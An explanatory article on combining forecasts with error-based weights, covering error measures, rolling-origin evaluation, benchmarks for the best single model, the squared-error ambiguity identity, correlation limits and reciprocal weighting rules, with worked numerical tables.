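# Combining forecasts with weights based on past errors: reciprocal and exponential schemes compared with the best single model

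## Forecast errors, weights and what counts as the best single model

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by taking a weighted average. A forecaster is any source of forecasts, whether a statistical model, a machine-learning model or a person. (Researchers in online learning, who treat prediction as a sequence of rounds, say "expert" instead.) The equal average gives every forecaster the same weight, while error-based schemes give more weight to forecasters whose past errors were smaller. Two common types of error-based scheme are reciprocal weights, which are proportional to one divided by a past error, and exponential weights, which shrink exponentially as past error grows. A simpler alternative is to pick one good model and use it alone. Which approach performs better depends a good deal on how one measures error and defines "the best single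 model".

An early example of combining estimates comes from 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the true weight (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). Forecasting researchers usually date the practice from Bates and Granger (1969), *The Combination of Forecasts*, which merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on each set's past errors. The combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either original. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, compiled a bibliography of more than 200 items and found the results "virtually unanimous" that combining improves accuracy, and that simple averages often do well. Wang and colleagues calculate that by 2021, 13.8% of the forecasting papers in the Web of Science database concerned combinations, but their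 search terms also catch "ensembles" and "pooling", so this overstates the share. More recently, *Opening the Black Box* (2025) applies both equal weights and weights inverse to historical error to forecasts of Singapore's GDP growth, and *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) builds combinations of ten models.

### Measuring error

A forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, e = y − f, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Scoring a forecaster over n forecasts means boiling n errors down to one number. The signs have to go first, or misses in opposite directions would cancel. The usual measures are:

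- mean squared error: MSE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n
- root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE, which brings the result back to the units of the data
- mean absolute error: MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

RMSE and MAE can disagree about who is better. Here are five days of sales with two forecasters, one steady and one erratic.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 20 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
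| Steady forecaster | 22 | 20 | 23 | 21 | 26 |
| Its error | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Erratic forecaster | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 18 |
| Its error | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +6 |

The steady forecaster has an MAE and an RMSE of 2.0. The erratic one has a lower MAE, 1.6, but a higher RMSE, 2.76, because its miss of 6 on the last day contributes 36 of its total squared error of 38. If one large miss is more harmful than several small ones of the same total size, RMSE is the more sensible score.

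Squared and absolute errors also favour different forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that minimising MSE or RMSE leads towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while minimising MAE leads towards the median. Suppose a spare part sells nothing on three days out of five and 10 units on the other two. A constant forecast of 4, the mean, has an RMSE of 4.9 and an MAE of 4.8. A constant forecast of 0, the median, has an RMSE of 6.3 and an MAE of 4.0. So a combination can lower RMSE while raising MAE, and weights based on squared errors need not be the right ones for MAE. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise published comparisons in which researchers score every method by MAE but train only their own to minimise absolute error. The conflict may often be mild, though. They also cite work by Koutsandreas and others in which, on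 large samples, the same methods performed best on many different measures.

Neither RMSE nor MAE allows a fair average across series on different scales, since a chain store's bread sales would swamp its saffron sales. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error for this purpose. MASE divides a forecaster's MAE by the MAE that a naive forecast, "same as last time", had on the data before the forecasts began:

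MASE = MAE / [(|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |y_T − y_(T−1)|) / (T − 1)]

where y₁ to y_T are the earlier observations. A MASE of 2 means errors about twice as large as the naive forecast's past errors. For data with a yearly or weekly cycle, analysts often use a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle.

Suppose sales on the five days before the table were 17, 20, 18, 21 and 19. The naive forecast's past errors average 2.5, so the steady forecaster has a MASE of 0.80 and the erratic one 0.64. Both are below 1, but both forecasters had larger average errors than the naive forecast over the test days. The naive errors on those days were 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, which give an MAE of 1.4 and a MASE of 0.56. The naive forecast's own MASE need not be 1 on new data, because the denominator comes from past errors. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time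 Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) makes this point for the seasonal version. Long horizons distort the scale in the other direction. A year-ahead forecast will usually look bad next to one-step-ahead naive errors, because forecasting one step ahead is easier.

### Errors from genuine forecasts

Error-based weights are reliable only if the errors come from forecasts of data that the forecaster had not seen. The standard way to get such errors is rolling-origin evaluation, where the origin is the last date whose data the forecasters may use at each step. With 36 months of data, an analyst might fit every forecaster to months 1 to 24, forecast month 25 and record each error. The analyst then adds month 25 to the data, refits and forecasts month 26. Repeating this through month 36 yields twelve errors per forecaster.

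The alternative, a fixed origin, tests every forecaster from only one date. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that a single outlier or sudden shift in level can then make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, rolls the origin through a test set of one complete year to keep fluctuations within the year from affecting the result. Some analysts let the fitting data grow at each step (an expanding window), while others keep its length constant by dropping the oldest observations (a rolling window). Refitting large machine-learning models at every step often takes too much computation. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), which describes a family of open-source forecasting tools, uses three non-overlapping origins with a 28-day horizon, re-estimates each model at every origin, and recomputes the MASE denominator from the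 data before that origin.

Errors on the fitting data are much easier to obtain than forecast errors, but they make flexible models look better than they are. A polynomial with 24 coefficients can pass exactly through 24 monthly observations, so its fitting error is zero, yet its forecast for month 25 may be absurd. A plain average of past sales can't be adjusted to match each observation, so its fitting errors stay large even if it forecasts better. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, advise against using the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted values, to estimate the size of future errors. If a combination used weights proportional to one over the fitting error, the polynomial would get all the weight.

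Even with genuine forecast errors, if the analyst tries many models or weighting rules on the same months and keeps whichever scored best, part of that score is luck. The remedy is to split the out-of-sample period in two. The analyst uses errors from the earlier part, the validation errors, to set the weights and choose the models, and uses the later part, the test period, only for the final score. The course notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeat a list by the statistician Chris Chatfield of unfair ways to "improve" forecasts, which includes choosing the model that best forecasts the test set and then presenting those same forecasts as its result. Even with a separate test period, reusing the validation data many times can still lead to overfitting. *Electricity Price Forecasting* searches 4,456 candidate combinations for a good set of ten models, using the same validation data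 that served to tune the models' settings, and acknowledges that this may overfit.

### Combinations, and three forecasters

Write f₁, …, f_N for the forecasts of N forecasters and w₁, …, w_N for their weights. The combination is

f_c = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N, with every weight at least zero and all weights summing to one.

If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and the highest individual forecast. Some regression methods drop one or both of these conditions.

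As a running example, suppose forecasters A, B and C had RMSEs of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on a shared validation period. Their MSEs are 0.64, 1.00 and 1.44, so C's error is 1.5 times A's by RMSE and 2.25 times A's by MSE. A weighting rule based on MSE will therefore separate A and C more sharply than the same rule using RMSE. If A forecasts 10 for tomorrow, B 12 and C 11, the equal average is 11. Illustrative weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 5.0 + 3.6 + 2.2 = 10.8, which is slightly closer to A's forecast. The combined forecast's accuracy also depends heavily on whether A, B and C tend to miss in the same direction at the same time, which can't be determined from their RMSEs.

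### Four benchmarks

A claim that a combination "reduces error by 10%" is incomplete until one knows the comparison. Four are in common use.

The *average member* is the mean of the members' errors, which is the error to expect from picking a forecaster at random. The *equal average* is the error of the forecasts' unweighted mean. If two people forecast 8 and 12 and the outcome is 10, the average member is 2 and the equal average is 0. In MAE or MSE, the equal average is never larger than the average member, so beating the average member is a low bar. *Combining forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) reports error reductions of 16% to 59% for election forecasts relative to the average member. It separately claims that, across six elections, the combination was on average more accurate than any of its component methods, but the percentages do not measure the size of that advantage.

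The *selected single model* is the forecaster with the smallest validation error, chosen before the test period begins. In the running example, it is A. The *best single model in hindsight* is the forecaster with the smallest error in the test period. This model may or may not be A, and we can identify it only after the test period ends.

Suppose that over the following year A's RMSE rises to 1.10, B's falls to 0.90 and C's stays at 1.20, while a weighted combination has an RMSE of 1.00 and the equal average 0.98.

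| Benchmark | Available in advance? | RMSE in the test year | The combination's RMSE of 1.00 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | Yes, as a random pick | 1.07 | 6% lower |
| Equal average | Yes | 0.98 | 2% higher |
| Selected single model (A) | Yes | 1.10 | 9% lower |
| Best single model in hindsight (B) | No | 0.90 | 11% higher |

One researcher could truthfully report that the combination beat the best model by 9%, and another that it lost to the best model by 11%, depending on which model each counted as best. In *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018) call it well established that combined forecasts are "better than the best", but that phrase doesn't specify which best model is meant. A few lines later they say only that a combination beats its best component in some cases.

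Hibon and Evgeniou (2005), in *To combine or not to combine*, compared individual forecasts with combinations on the 3,003 time series of the M3-competition, a large forecasting contest. With hindsight, the best individual forecasts were on average as accurate as the best combinations. When Hibon and Evgeniou chose in advance, using a simple selection criterion, the combinations they selected were less variable and significantly more accurate than the individual forecasts they selected. The second comparison is the relevant one for someone who has to issue a forecast, because they must choose before the outcome is known.

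*Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, 2026) states its benchmark clearly. It covers 94 measurements and treatments of intensive-care patients in five hospital databases. Fracarolli and Riezler chose the single model and fitted the combination weights on the same validation data, then scored both once on test patients. The combination, a fitted scheme more elaborate than reciprocal or exponential weights, had an MSE 6.1% to 11.0% below that of the selected single model, or about 3% to 6% lower in RMSE, the square root of MSE. The benchmark also depends on which models are candidates. When Fracarolli and Riezler later added three more methods, one of them, a gradient-boosted tree, became the selected single model in all five databases, and the combination's MSE was only 2.9% to 5.9% lower than the tree's.

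Online-learning theorists deliberately use the hindsight benchmark. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) follows the usual definition of regret, which is the combination's cumulative loss, such as squared error, minus that of the best forecaster in hindsight. A combination with small regret does nearly as well as that forecaster, even though no one knew beforehand which one it would be, but it need not do better.

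Some researchers also report an "oracle" that picks the forecaster separately for each outcome, after seeing it. The best single model in hindsight, by contrast, must stay the same throughout the test period. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) gives an example of how misleading the oracle can be. The outcome is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the two candidate forecasts are −1 and 1. The oracle is always right. The best weighted average available beforehand is 0, which always has a squared error of 1, so no weighting rule can match the oracle. If the outcome is 0 instead, the oracle has a squared error of 1 because it is limited to one of the candidates, while their average is exactly right.

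## Why a weighted average can have a smaller error than its best member

When two forecasts miss in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel, so the average can be closer to the outcome than either forecast. But adding a weaker forecaster also brings larger errors into the average. A combination beats its best member over a whole test period only if the cancelling reduces the error by more than these larger errors increase it. For squared error, simple algebra separates the two effects exactly.

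### The squared-error identity

For a single outcome y and weights that sum to one,

(y − f_c)² = Σ wᵢ(y − fᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f_c)²

where Σ means "add up over all forecasters". The combination's squared error equals the weighted average of the members' squared errors, minus the weighted spread of their forecasts around the combination. The proof has three steps:

1. Write each member's error as y − fᵢ = (y − f_c) − (fᵢ − f_c).
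2. Square both sides, multiply by wᵢ and add up. This gives Σ wᵢ(y − fᵢ)² = (y − f_c)² − 2(y − f_c) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f_c) + Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f_c)².
3. The middle term is zero, because Σ wᵢfᵢ is f_c by definition. Moving the last term to the other side gives the identity.

In the running example, A forecasts 10, B forecasts 12 and C forecasts 11. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined forecast of 10.8. Here is the identity for two possible outcomes.

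| Outcome | Squared errors of A, B, C | Their weighted average | Spread | Combination's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 14 | 16, 4, 9 | 11.00 | 0.76 | 10.24 |

In both rows, the combination's squared error is 0.76 lower than the weighted average of its members' squared errors. But C has a smaller error than the combination when the outcome is 11, and both B and C do when it is 14. With non-negative weights the spread can't be negative, so the identity guarantees that the combination's squared error never exceeds the weighted average, though it can exceed the best member's.

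Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derive the identity for neural networks and call the spread "ambiguity". They point out that one can compute it before knowing the outcome, which is why it is 0.76 throughout the table. If all members give the same forecast, the spread is zero and combining them does not reduce the error.

With fixed weights, the identity also holds for averages over a test period, so the combination's MSE is the weighted average of the members' MSEs minus the average spread. The combination therefore beats the best member only when the average spread exceeds the gap between the weighted average MSE and the best member's MSE. A, B and C have MSEs of 0.64, 1.00 and 1.44. With equal weights the average is 1.03, so the spread has to be more than 0.39. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the average is 0.91, and a spread of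 more than 0.27 is enough. Shifting nearly all the weight to A would shrink both the gap and the spread towards zero.

Deliberately making forecasters disagree doesn't necessarily reduce the combined error. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples of a simple function, and held out different examples from each network so that the networks would differ more. Holding out 40 examples per network gave about the same combined error as holding out none, and in other set-ups the error went up or down. Holding out examples left each network with less data to learn from, which could cancel the gain from disagreement.

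### Absolute error

The identity applies only to squared error, as *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) notes. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) derives similar identities for a range of other losses, but in these the loss determines how to combine the forecasts. The ordinary average corresponds to squared error, so a weighted average scored by absolute error needs a separate argument.

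Let L be the weighted sum of the absolute errors of the members whose forecasts were too low, and H the same sum for those whose forecasts were too high. The weighted average of the members' absolute errors is L + H. The combination's absolute error is the difference between L and H, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The combination's error is therefore smaller than the members' average error by twice the smaller of L and H.

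If every forecast falls on the same side of the outcome, one of the two sums is zero and so is the gain. When the outcome is 14, A, B and C are all too low, and the combination's absolute error of 3.2 is exactly the weighted average of theirs. When the outcome is 11, L is 0.5 and H is 0.3, so the combination's error is 0.2, while the weighted average of the individual errors is 0.8. Larrick and Soll (2006) use the term "bracketing" for cases where two people's estimates fall on different sides of the truth. If this happens even once, the average of the two estimates must have a lower mean absolute error than the average judge.

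Averaging helps more under squared error because it also reduces the error when forecasts miss on the same side by different amounts. Errors of 2 and 4 average to 3, which has a square of 9, whereas the average of the two squared errors is 10.

The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that over two days forecaster D has errors of 1 and 5, and forecaster E has errors of 6 and 2. The table shows the pair first with their errors on the same side of the outcome, then with their errors on opposite sides.

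| | Error on day 1 | Error on day 2 | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.61 |
| E, same side as D | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.47 |
| Equal average of D and E | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.50 |
| E, opposite side from D | −6 | −2 | 4.0 | 4.47 |
| Equal average of D and E | −2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.06 |

In the same-side case, the equal average has a lower RMSE than D but a higher MAE. In the opposite-side case, it has a lower RMSE and a lower MAE than D, even though E's own RMSE and MAE haven't changed. If forecasts always miss on the same side of the outcome, the combination's MAE is the weighted average of the members' MAEs, so it can't be lower than the best member's. Wang and colleagues write that forecasts on opposite sides of the outcome are desirable but rare, because the models usually share data and methods. An improvement in RMSE is therefore weak evidence of an improvement in MAE.

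### How much correlation two forecasters can have

The correlation of two forecasters' errors measures how strongly they tend to miss in the same direction at the same time. It ranges from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always in step), with 0 meaning unrelated. If both forecasters' errors are unbiased (average zero), one can calculate the highest correlation at which combining their forecasts still beats the better forecaster.

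Choose units so that the better forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the standard deviation of the worse forecaster's errors in those units, so r is at least 1, and let ρ be the correlation. For unbiased errors the standard deviation is the RMSE, so r = 1.2 means that the worse forecaster's RMSE is 20% larger. Give the better forecaster weight w and the worse one 1 − w. The combination then has

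MSE = w² + (1 − w)²r² + 2w(1 − w)rρ

The better forecaster alone has an MSE of 1. Requiring the combination's MSE to be below 1, moving w² to the other side and dividing by 1 − w leaves

(1 − w)r² + 2wrρ < 1 + w, or ρ < [1 + w − (1 − w)r²] / (2wr)

This holds for any weighting rule, including exponential weights, once one knows w. For equal and reciprocal weights it gives the first three of these limits:

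| Weights | Weight on the better forecaster | The combination wins if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/2 | (3 − r²) / (2r) |
| Reciprocal RMSE | r / (1 + r) | (1 + r)² / (2r²) − 1 |
| Reciprocal MSE | r² / (1 + r²) | (1 + r²) / (2r³) |
| Best possible | depends on ρ | 1/r |

The last row comes from minimising the MSE over w. The best weight on the worse forecaster is (1 − rρ) / (1 + r² − 2rρ), which is positive only if ρ is below 1/r. Above that, no non-negative weighting can beat the better forecaster. In numbers, the limits are:

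| r | Equal | Reciprocal RMSE | Reciprocal MSE | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

When the forecasters are about equally good, the choice between equal and reciprocal weights hardly matters, because reciprocal weights are then nearly equal. The choice matters more as the gap in accuracy grows. Once the worse forecaster's RMSE is more than about 1.73 times the better one's, the equal average beats the better forecaster only if their errors are negatively correlated. With reciprocal-MSE weights, the average can still beat the better forecaster when the errors have a small enough positive correlation, however large the gap, because these weights are the best possible when the errors are uncorrelated.

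Suppose forecasters A and B have RMSEs of 0.8 and 1.0, a ratio of r = 1.25, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The equal average has an RMSE of 0.806, slightly worse than A alone. Reciprocal-RMSE weights reduce it to 0.795, reciprocal-MSE weights to 0.787, and the best possible weights to 0.776. If the correlation were 0.9, the equal average and both reciprocal schemes would be less accurate than A. These figures assume that the analyst knows the true error sizes. Weights estimated from a short record are noisy, so in practice the correlation must be somewhat lower for a weighted average to beat A.

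### Models trained on the same data

Forecast errors are usually strongly correlated, partly because some events, such as unexpected economic shocks, surprise every forecaster. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, describes each forecaster's error as the sum of a common part, which includes the effect of such shocks, and an individual part. Averaging shrinks only the individual part. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of real GDP, Elliott found just one negative correlation among 1,229 pairs of forecasters. Few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1.

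Models trained on the same series face the same shocks and extrapolate the same history, so their errors tend to be correlated. *Nexus* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 among pretrained time-series models that forecast series without further training. *Nexus* also produces forecasts from text about events, and on weather and electricity data the errors of those forecasts correlate with the pretrained models' errors at only 0.31 to 0.51. On financial markets, where the text is less informative, correlations across all the forecasters are 0.78 to 0.88.

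Language models are also alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models that forecast events.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, examined models submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For forecasts of weekly cases, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into groups of similar ones, the average correlation within groups was 0.82 with three groups and 0.91 with four.

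Turning the limits around shows how much less accurate a second forecaster can be before combining stops paying off.

| Forecasters | Error correlation | Largest tolerable excess RMSE, equal weights | Reciprocal MSE | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and event-based, weather and electricity (*Nexus*) | 0.31–0.51 | 30–45% | 45–101% | 96–223% |
| COVID-19 case models, average pair (Dudley and Eisenberg) | 0.60 | 23% | 32% | 67% |
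| Language models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 13% | 14% | 30% |
| Pretrained models with each other (*Nexus*) | 0.86–0.94 | 3–7% | 3–8% | 6–16% |

So an event-based forecaster can be a third worse than a pretrained model and still be worth adding at many of these correlations. A second pretrained model is worth adding only if it is almost as good as the first.

In *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, Brini (2026) combined a pretrained model with a conventional statistical one to forecast how strongly the prices of 50 financial assets would fluctuate. The best pretrained model, Tiny Time Mixers, was only slightly more accurate than Log-HAR, a regression on past daily, weekly and monthly volatility. Because the two made different errors, their equally weighted average matched the best single model. Brini's main score, unlike RMSE, penalises forecasts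 that are too low more than forecasts that are too high.

High correlation between forecasters' errors keeps the gain from combining small. If N unbiased forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have correlation ρ, their equal average has an MSE of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N times that of one forecaster. With ρ = 0.9, averaging two lowers RMSE by 2.5%, and averaging infinitely many lowers it by 5%. With ρ = 0.6, ten forecasters lower it by 20% and infinitely many by 23%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* estimates that three language models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but this formula gives 1.2.

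The COVID-19 hub combined many models but was only slightly more accurate than the best one. Dudley and Eisenberg cite an evaluation of 28 models in which the hub's combination had an MAE of 0.66 relative to a naive forecast, against 0.67 for the best single model in hindsight and 0.87 for the median model. That evaluation covered forecasts of deaths, so the correlations for case forecasts explain the result only indirectly.

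Dudley and Eisenberg argue that the usual incentives make the problem worse. Modellers tune each model for its own accuracy, and combiners then weight the models by the same score, so nobody is rewarded for building a model that differs from the others. Reciprocal and exponential weights, in their basic forms, also ignore whether a forecaster's errors differ from the others'. If three forecasters are equally accurate, but two are exact copies and the third's errors are uncorrelated with theirs, both rules give each forecaster a third of the weight. The copies then get two thirds between them, and the combination's MSE is 0.56 times a single forecaster's. Giving the third forecaster half the weight would lower this to 0.50.

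*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested teams of language models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament and concluded that the useful members are both accurate and weakly correlated with the others.

### Shared bias

The correlation limits assume that errors average zero. A biased forecaster's MSE is the variance of its errors plus the square of its average error. The combination's bias is the weighted average of the members' biases, so opposite biases cancel and a shared bias remains in full. If every model forecasts 5 units too low on average, so does any combination whose weights sum to one. In the squared-error identity, a shared bias raises every member's error without adding to the spread among their forecasts.

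Suppose two forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If both are unbiased, averaging their forecasts lowers RMSE by 13%, from 1 to 0.87. If both instead have a bias of 1, averaging lowers RMSE by only 6%, from 1.41 to 1.32.

The limits in the tables also work for biased forecasters if the analyst uses the ratio of RMSEs for r and calculates the correlation without first subtracting each forecaster's average error. In the example, leaving in the average errors raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.75.

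Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* that weights that sum to one keep a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased. Such weights don't correct a bias that all the members have. Adding a constant equal to the combination's average past error corrects this bias, but only if the bias persists.

### When a single model beats the equal average

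For more than two forecasters, Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, give a general condition. It is easiest to see in a table with the forecasters' MSEs on the diagonal and the covariances of their errors everywhere else. (For unbiased errors, the covariance is the correlation times the two RMSEs.) If A, B and C have errors that all correlate at 0.5, the table is:

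| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.44 |

The equal average's MSE is the mean of all nine entries, 0.67, so model A, with an MSE of 0.64, beats it. If all the correlations were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the mean would fall to 0.61 and the equal average would beat A. Even at a correlation of 0.5, reciprocal-MSE weights beat A, giving the combination an MSE of 0.60.

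Chan and Pauwels assume that every other model's error equals the error of an ideal best forecast plus a deviation independent of that error. Under that assumption, no combination can beat the ideal forecast. With two forecasters, the correlation ρ between their errors is then 1/r, where r is the ratio of the larger error standard deviation to the smaller, and even the best possible weights give no improvement. The best model in a real set seldom meets this assumption, which is why a combination can sometimes beat it.

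They also argue that real models will rarely satisfy the condition for beating the equal average. If the models' deviations are uncorrelated, a single model's deviation variance must be below 1/N of the models' average variance, which is hard to achieve when N is large. Chan and Pauwels (2018), in *Some theoretical results on forecast combinations*, likewise report that a combination's MSE falls as the number of models grows.

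Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, objects that this explains too little because real forecast errors are correlated. With ten forecasters, covariances make up 90% of the entries in the error covariance matrix, and adding forecasters doesn't make them vanish. The objection seems right for models that share data and methods, because their deviations will tend to be correlated too.

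Käso instead derives limits on the average correlation from r, now defined as the largest RMSE divided by the smallest. If no pair of errors is negatively correlated, the equal average is at least as good as the best member whenever the average correlation is at most (N/r² − 1)/(N − 1). The equal average should usually beat the best member up to a looser limit of [2N/(1 + r²) − 1]/(N − 1). For five forecasters and r = 1.2, the two limits are 0.62 and 0.77.

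Käso checked both limits on the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, averaging the 5, 10 or 15 most accurate of 25 forecasts for each series. Below the strict limit, the equal average was at least as good as the member that proved best in hindsight in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of series and the number of forecasts. This share averaged 71.5% between the two limits and ranged from 0.1% to 12% above the looser one.

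A short test period can also make a combination look better than it is. Chan and Pauwels (2015) simulated data from a known process and compared the equal average of two flawed models with forecasts from the true process, which are better by construction. With only five test forecasts, the equal average still had the lower MSE in about 42% of 1,000 runs. This happened in about 15% of runs with 100 test forecasts and in none with 500.

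## Reciprocal weights

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger object to choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other. They argue that the discarded forecast usually contains useful information, either because it draws on variables that the other ignores or because it assumes a different relationship between the same variables. They warn that in the second case, combining the forecasts doesn't always improve on the better one. They derive the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error, and reciprocal weights are a special case of these.

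### The variance-minimising weights

*Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) sets out the derivation for two unbiased forecasters. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be their MSEs (equal to their error variances because the errors average zero), ρ the correlation of their errors, and λ the weight on the second forecaster.

1. Because the weights sum to one, the combination's error is the weighted average of the two errors: e_c = (1 − λ)e₁ + λe₂.
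2. Squaring this and taking the average gives MSE = (1 − λ)²σ₁² + λ²σ₂² + 2λ(1 − λ)ρσ₁σ₂.
3. At the minimum, the slope with respect to λ is zero: −2(1 − λ)σ₁² + 2λσ₂² + 2(1 − 2λ)ρσ₁σ₂ = 0.
4. Solving for λ gives λ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the formula shrinks to

λ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = (1/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is the reciprocal-MSE rule. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight is one half whatever the correlation.

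Forecasters A and B from the running example have RMSEs of 0.8 and 1.0. Reciprocal-MSE weights give A 0.61 and B 0.39 whatever the correlation between their errors, although the best weights change a great deal with that correlation.

| Error correlation | Best weight on A | Best weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | −0.40 |

A negative weight on B means moving away from B's forecast. If A forecasts 10 and B forecasts 12, the last row gives 9.2.

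Nobody knows the correlation exactly. If the true value is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.85, B's weight changes from 0.09 to −0.14. With ten forecasters there are 45 correlations to estimate, and the weights are especially unstable when the errors are strongly correlated. Bates and Granger therefore suggested leaving the correlations out. According to Wang and colleagues, later work by Newbold and Granger (1974) and by Winkler and Makridakis (1983) found that rules that ignore correlations do better in practice than rules that estimate them. Winkler and Makridakis tried five ways of setting weights, two of which beat the other three as well as the individual methods and the equal average.

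### Two early examples

The airline example goes back to Barnard, who in 1963 averaged two sets of forecasts of monthly passenger miles. One set came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, and the other from a Box-Jenkins model, which relates each value to earlier values and errors. Over the twelve months of 1953, Bates and Granger report error variances of 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for the equally weighted average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces their table but correctly relabels these figures as mean squared errors.

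The average's RMSE was 11% below that of the better method. The three figures imply an error correlation of about 0.56, well below the 0.96 at which averaging two methods this close in accuracy stops helping. Unequal weights could have added almost nothing, because reciprocal-MSE weights would have been 0.49 and 0.51, and even the best possible weights, known only afterwards, would have been 0.48 and 0.52.

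In Bates and Granger's other example, the two forecasts differ more in accuracy. It uses a straight and an exponential trend line to forecast the yearly output of the British gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965. Clements gives recalculated errors, which we can use to work out what each rule would have achieved with hindsight.

| Forecast | Weight on the straight line | Sum of squared errors |
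|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 263.3 |
| Exponential trend | 0 | 84.4 |
| Equal average | 0.50 | about 110 |
| Reciprocal MSE | 0.24 | about 81 |
| Bates and Granger's fixed weights | 0.16 | 78.8 |

Here reciprocal-MSE weights have an RMSE about 2% lower than the better forecaster's, while the equal average does worse than that forecaster. The gain came from opposite biases, with the straight line too low on average and the exponential trend too high. When each forecast is corrected by adding the average of its own past errors, the exponential trend alone has a sum of 77.0, and giving the straight line any positive weight increases that sum. The derivation above assumes unbiased forecasts, so it makes sense to correct any bias before setting the weights.

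### The family of rules

All the rules in this family have the same form. Take a measure of each forecaster's past error, take its reciprocal, and divide by the sum of the reciprocals so that the weights add up to one. World Bank's *Forecast Combination*, a technical guide, follows Stock and Watson (1998) in adding a power, κ (kappa):

wᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ^κ) / (1/MSE₁^κ + … + 1/MSE_N^κ)

With κ = 0, every forecaster gets the same weight. Setting κ = ½ gives reciprocal-RMSE weights, and κ = 1 gives reciprocal-MSE weights. As κ grows, the weight on the forecaster with the smallest past error approaches one, so the combined forecast approaches that forecaster's own.

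Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006) use ranks instead: the most accurate forecaster gets a weight proportional to 1, the next to 1/2, the next to 1/3, and so on. For A, B and C, with RMSEs of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and forecasts of 10, 12 and 11, the rules give:

| Rule | A | B | C | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average (κ = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 11.00 |
| 1/RMSE (κ = ½) | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 10.92 |
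| 1/MAE, if errors are normally distributed | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 10.92 |
| 1/MSE (κ = 1) | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 10.83 |
| 1/MSE² (κ = 2) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 10.63 |
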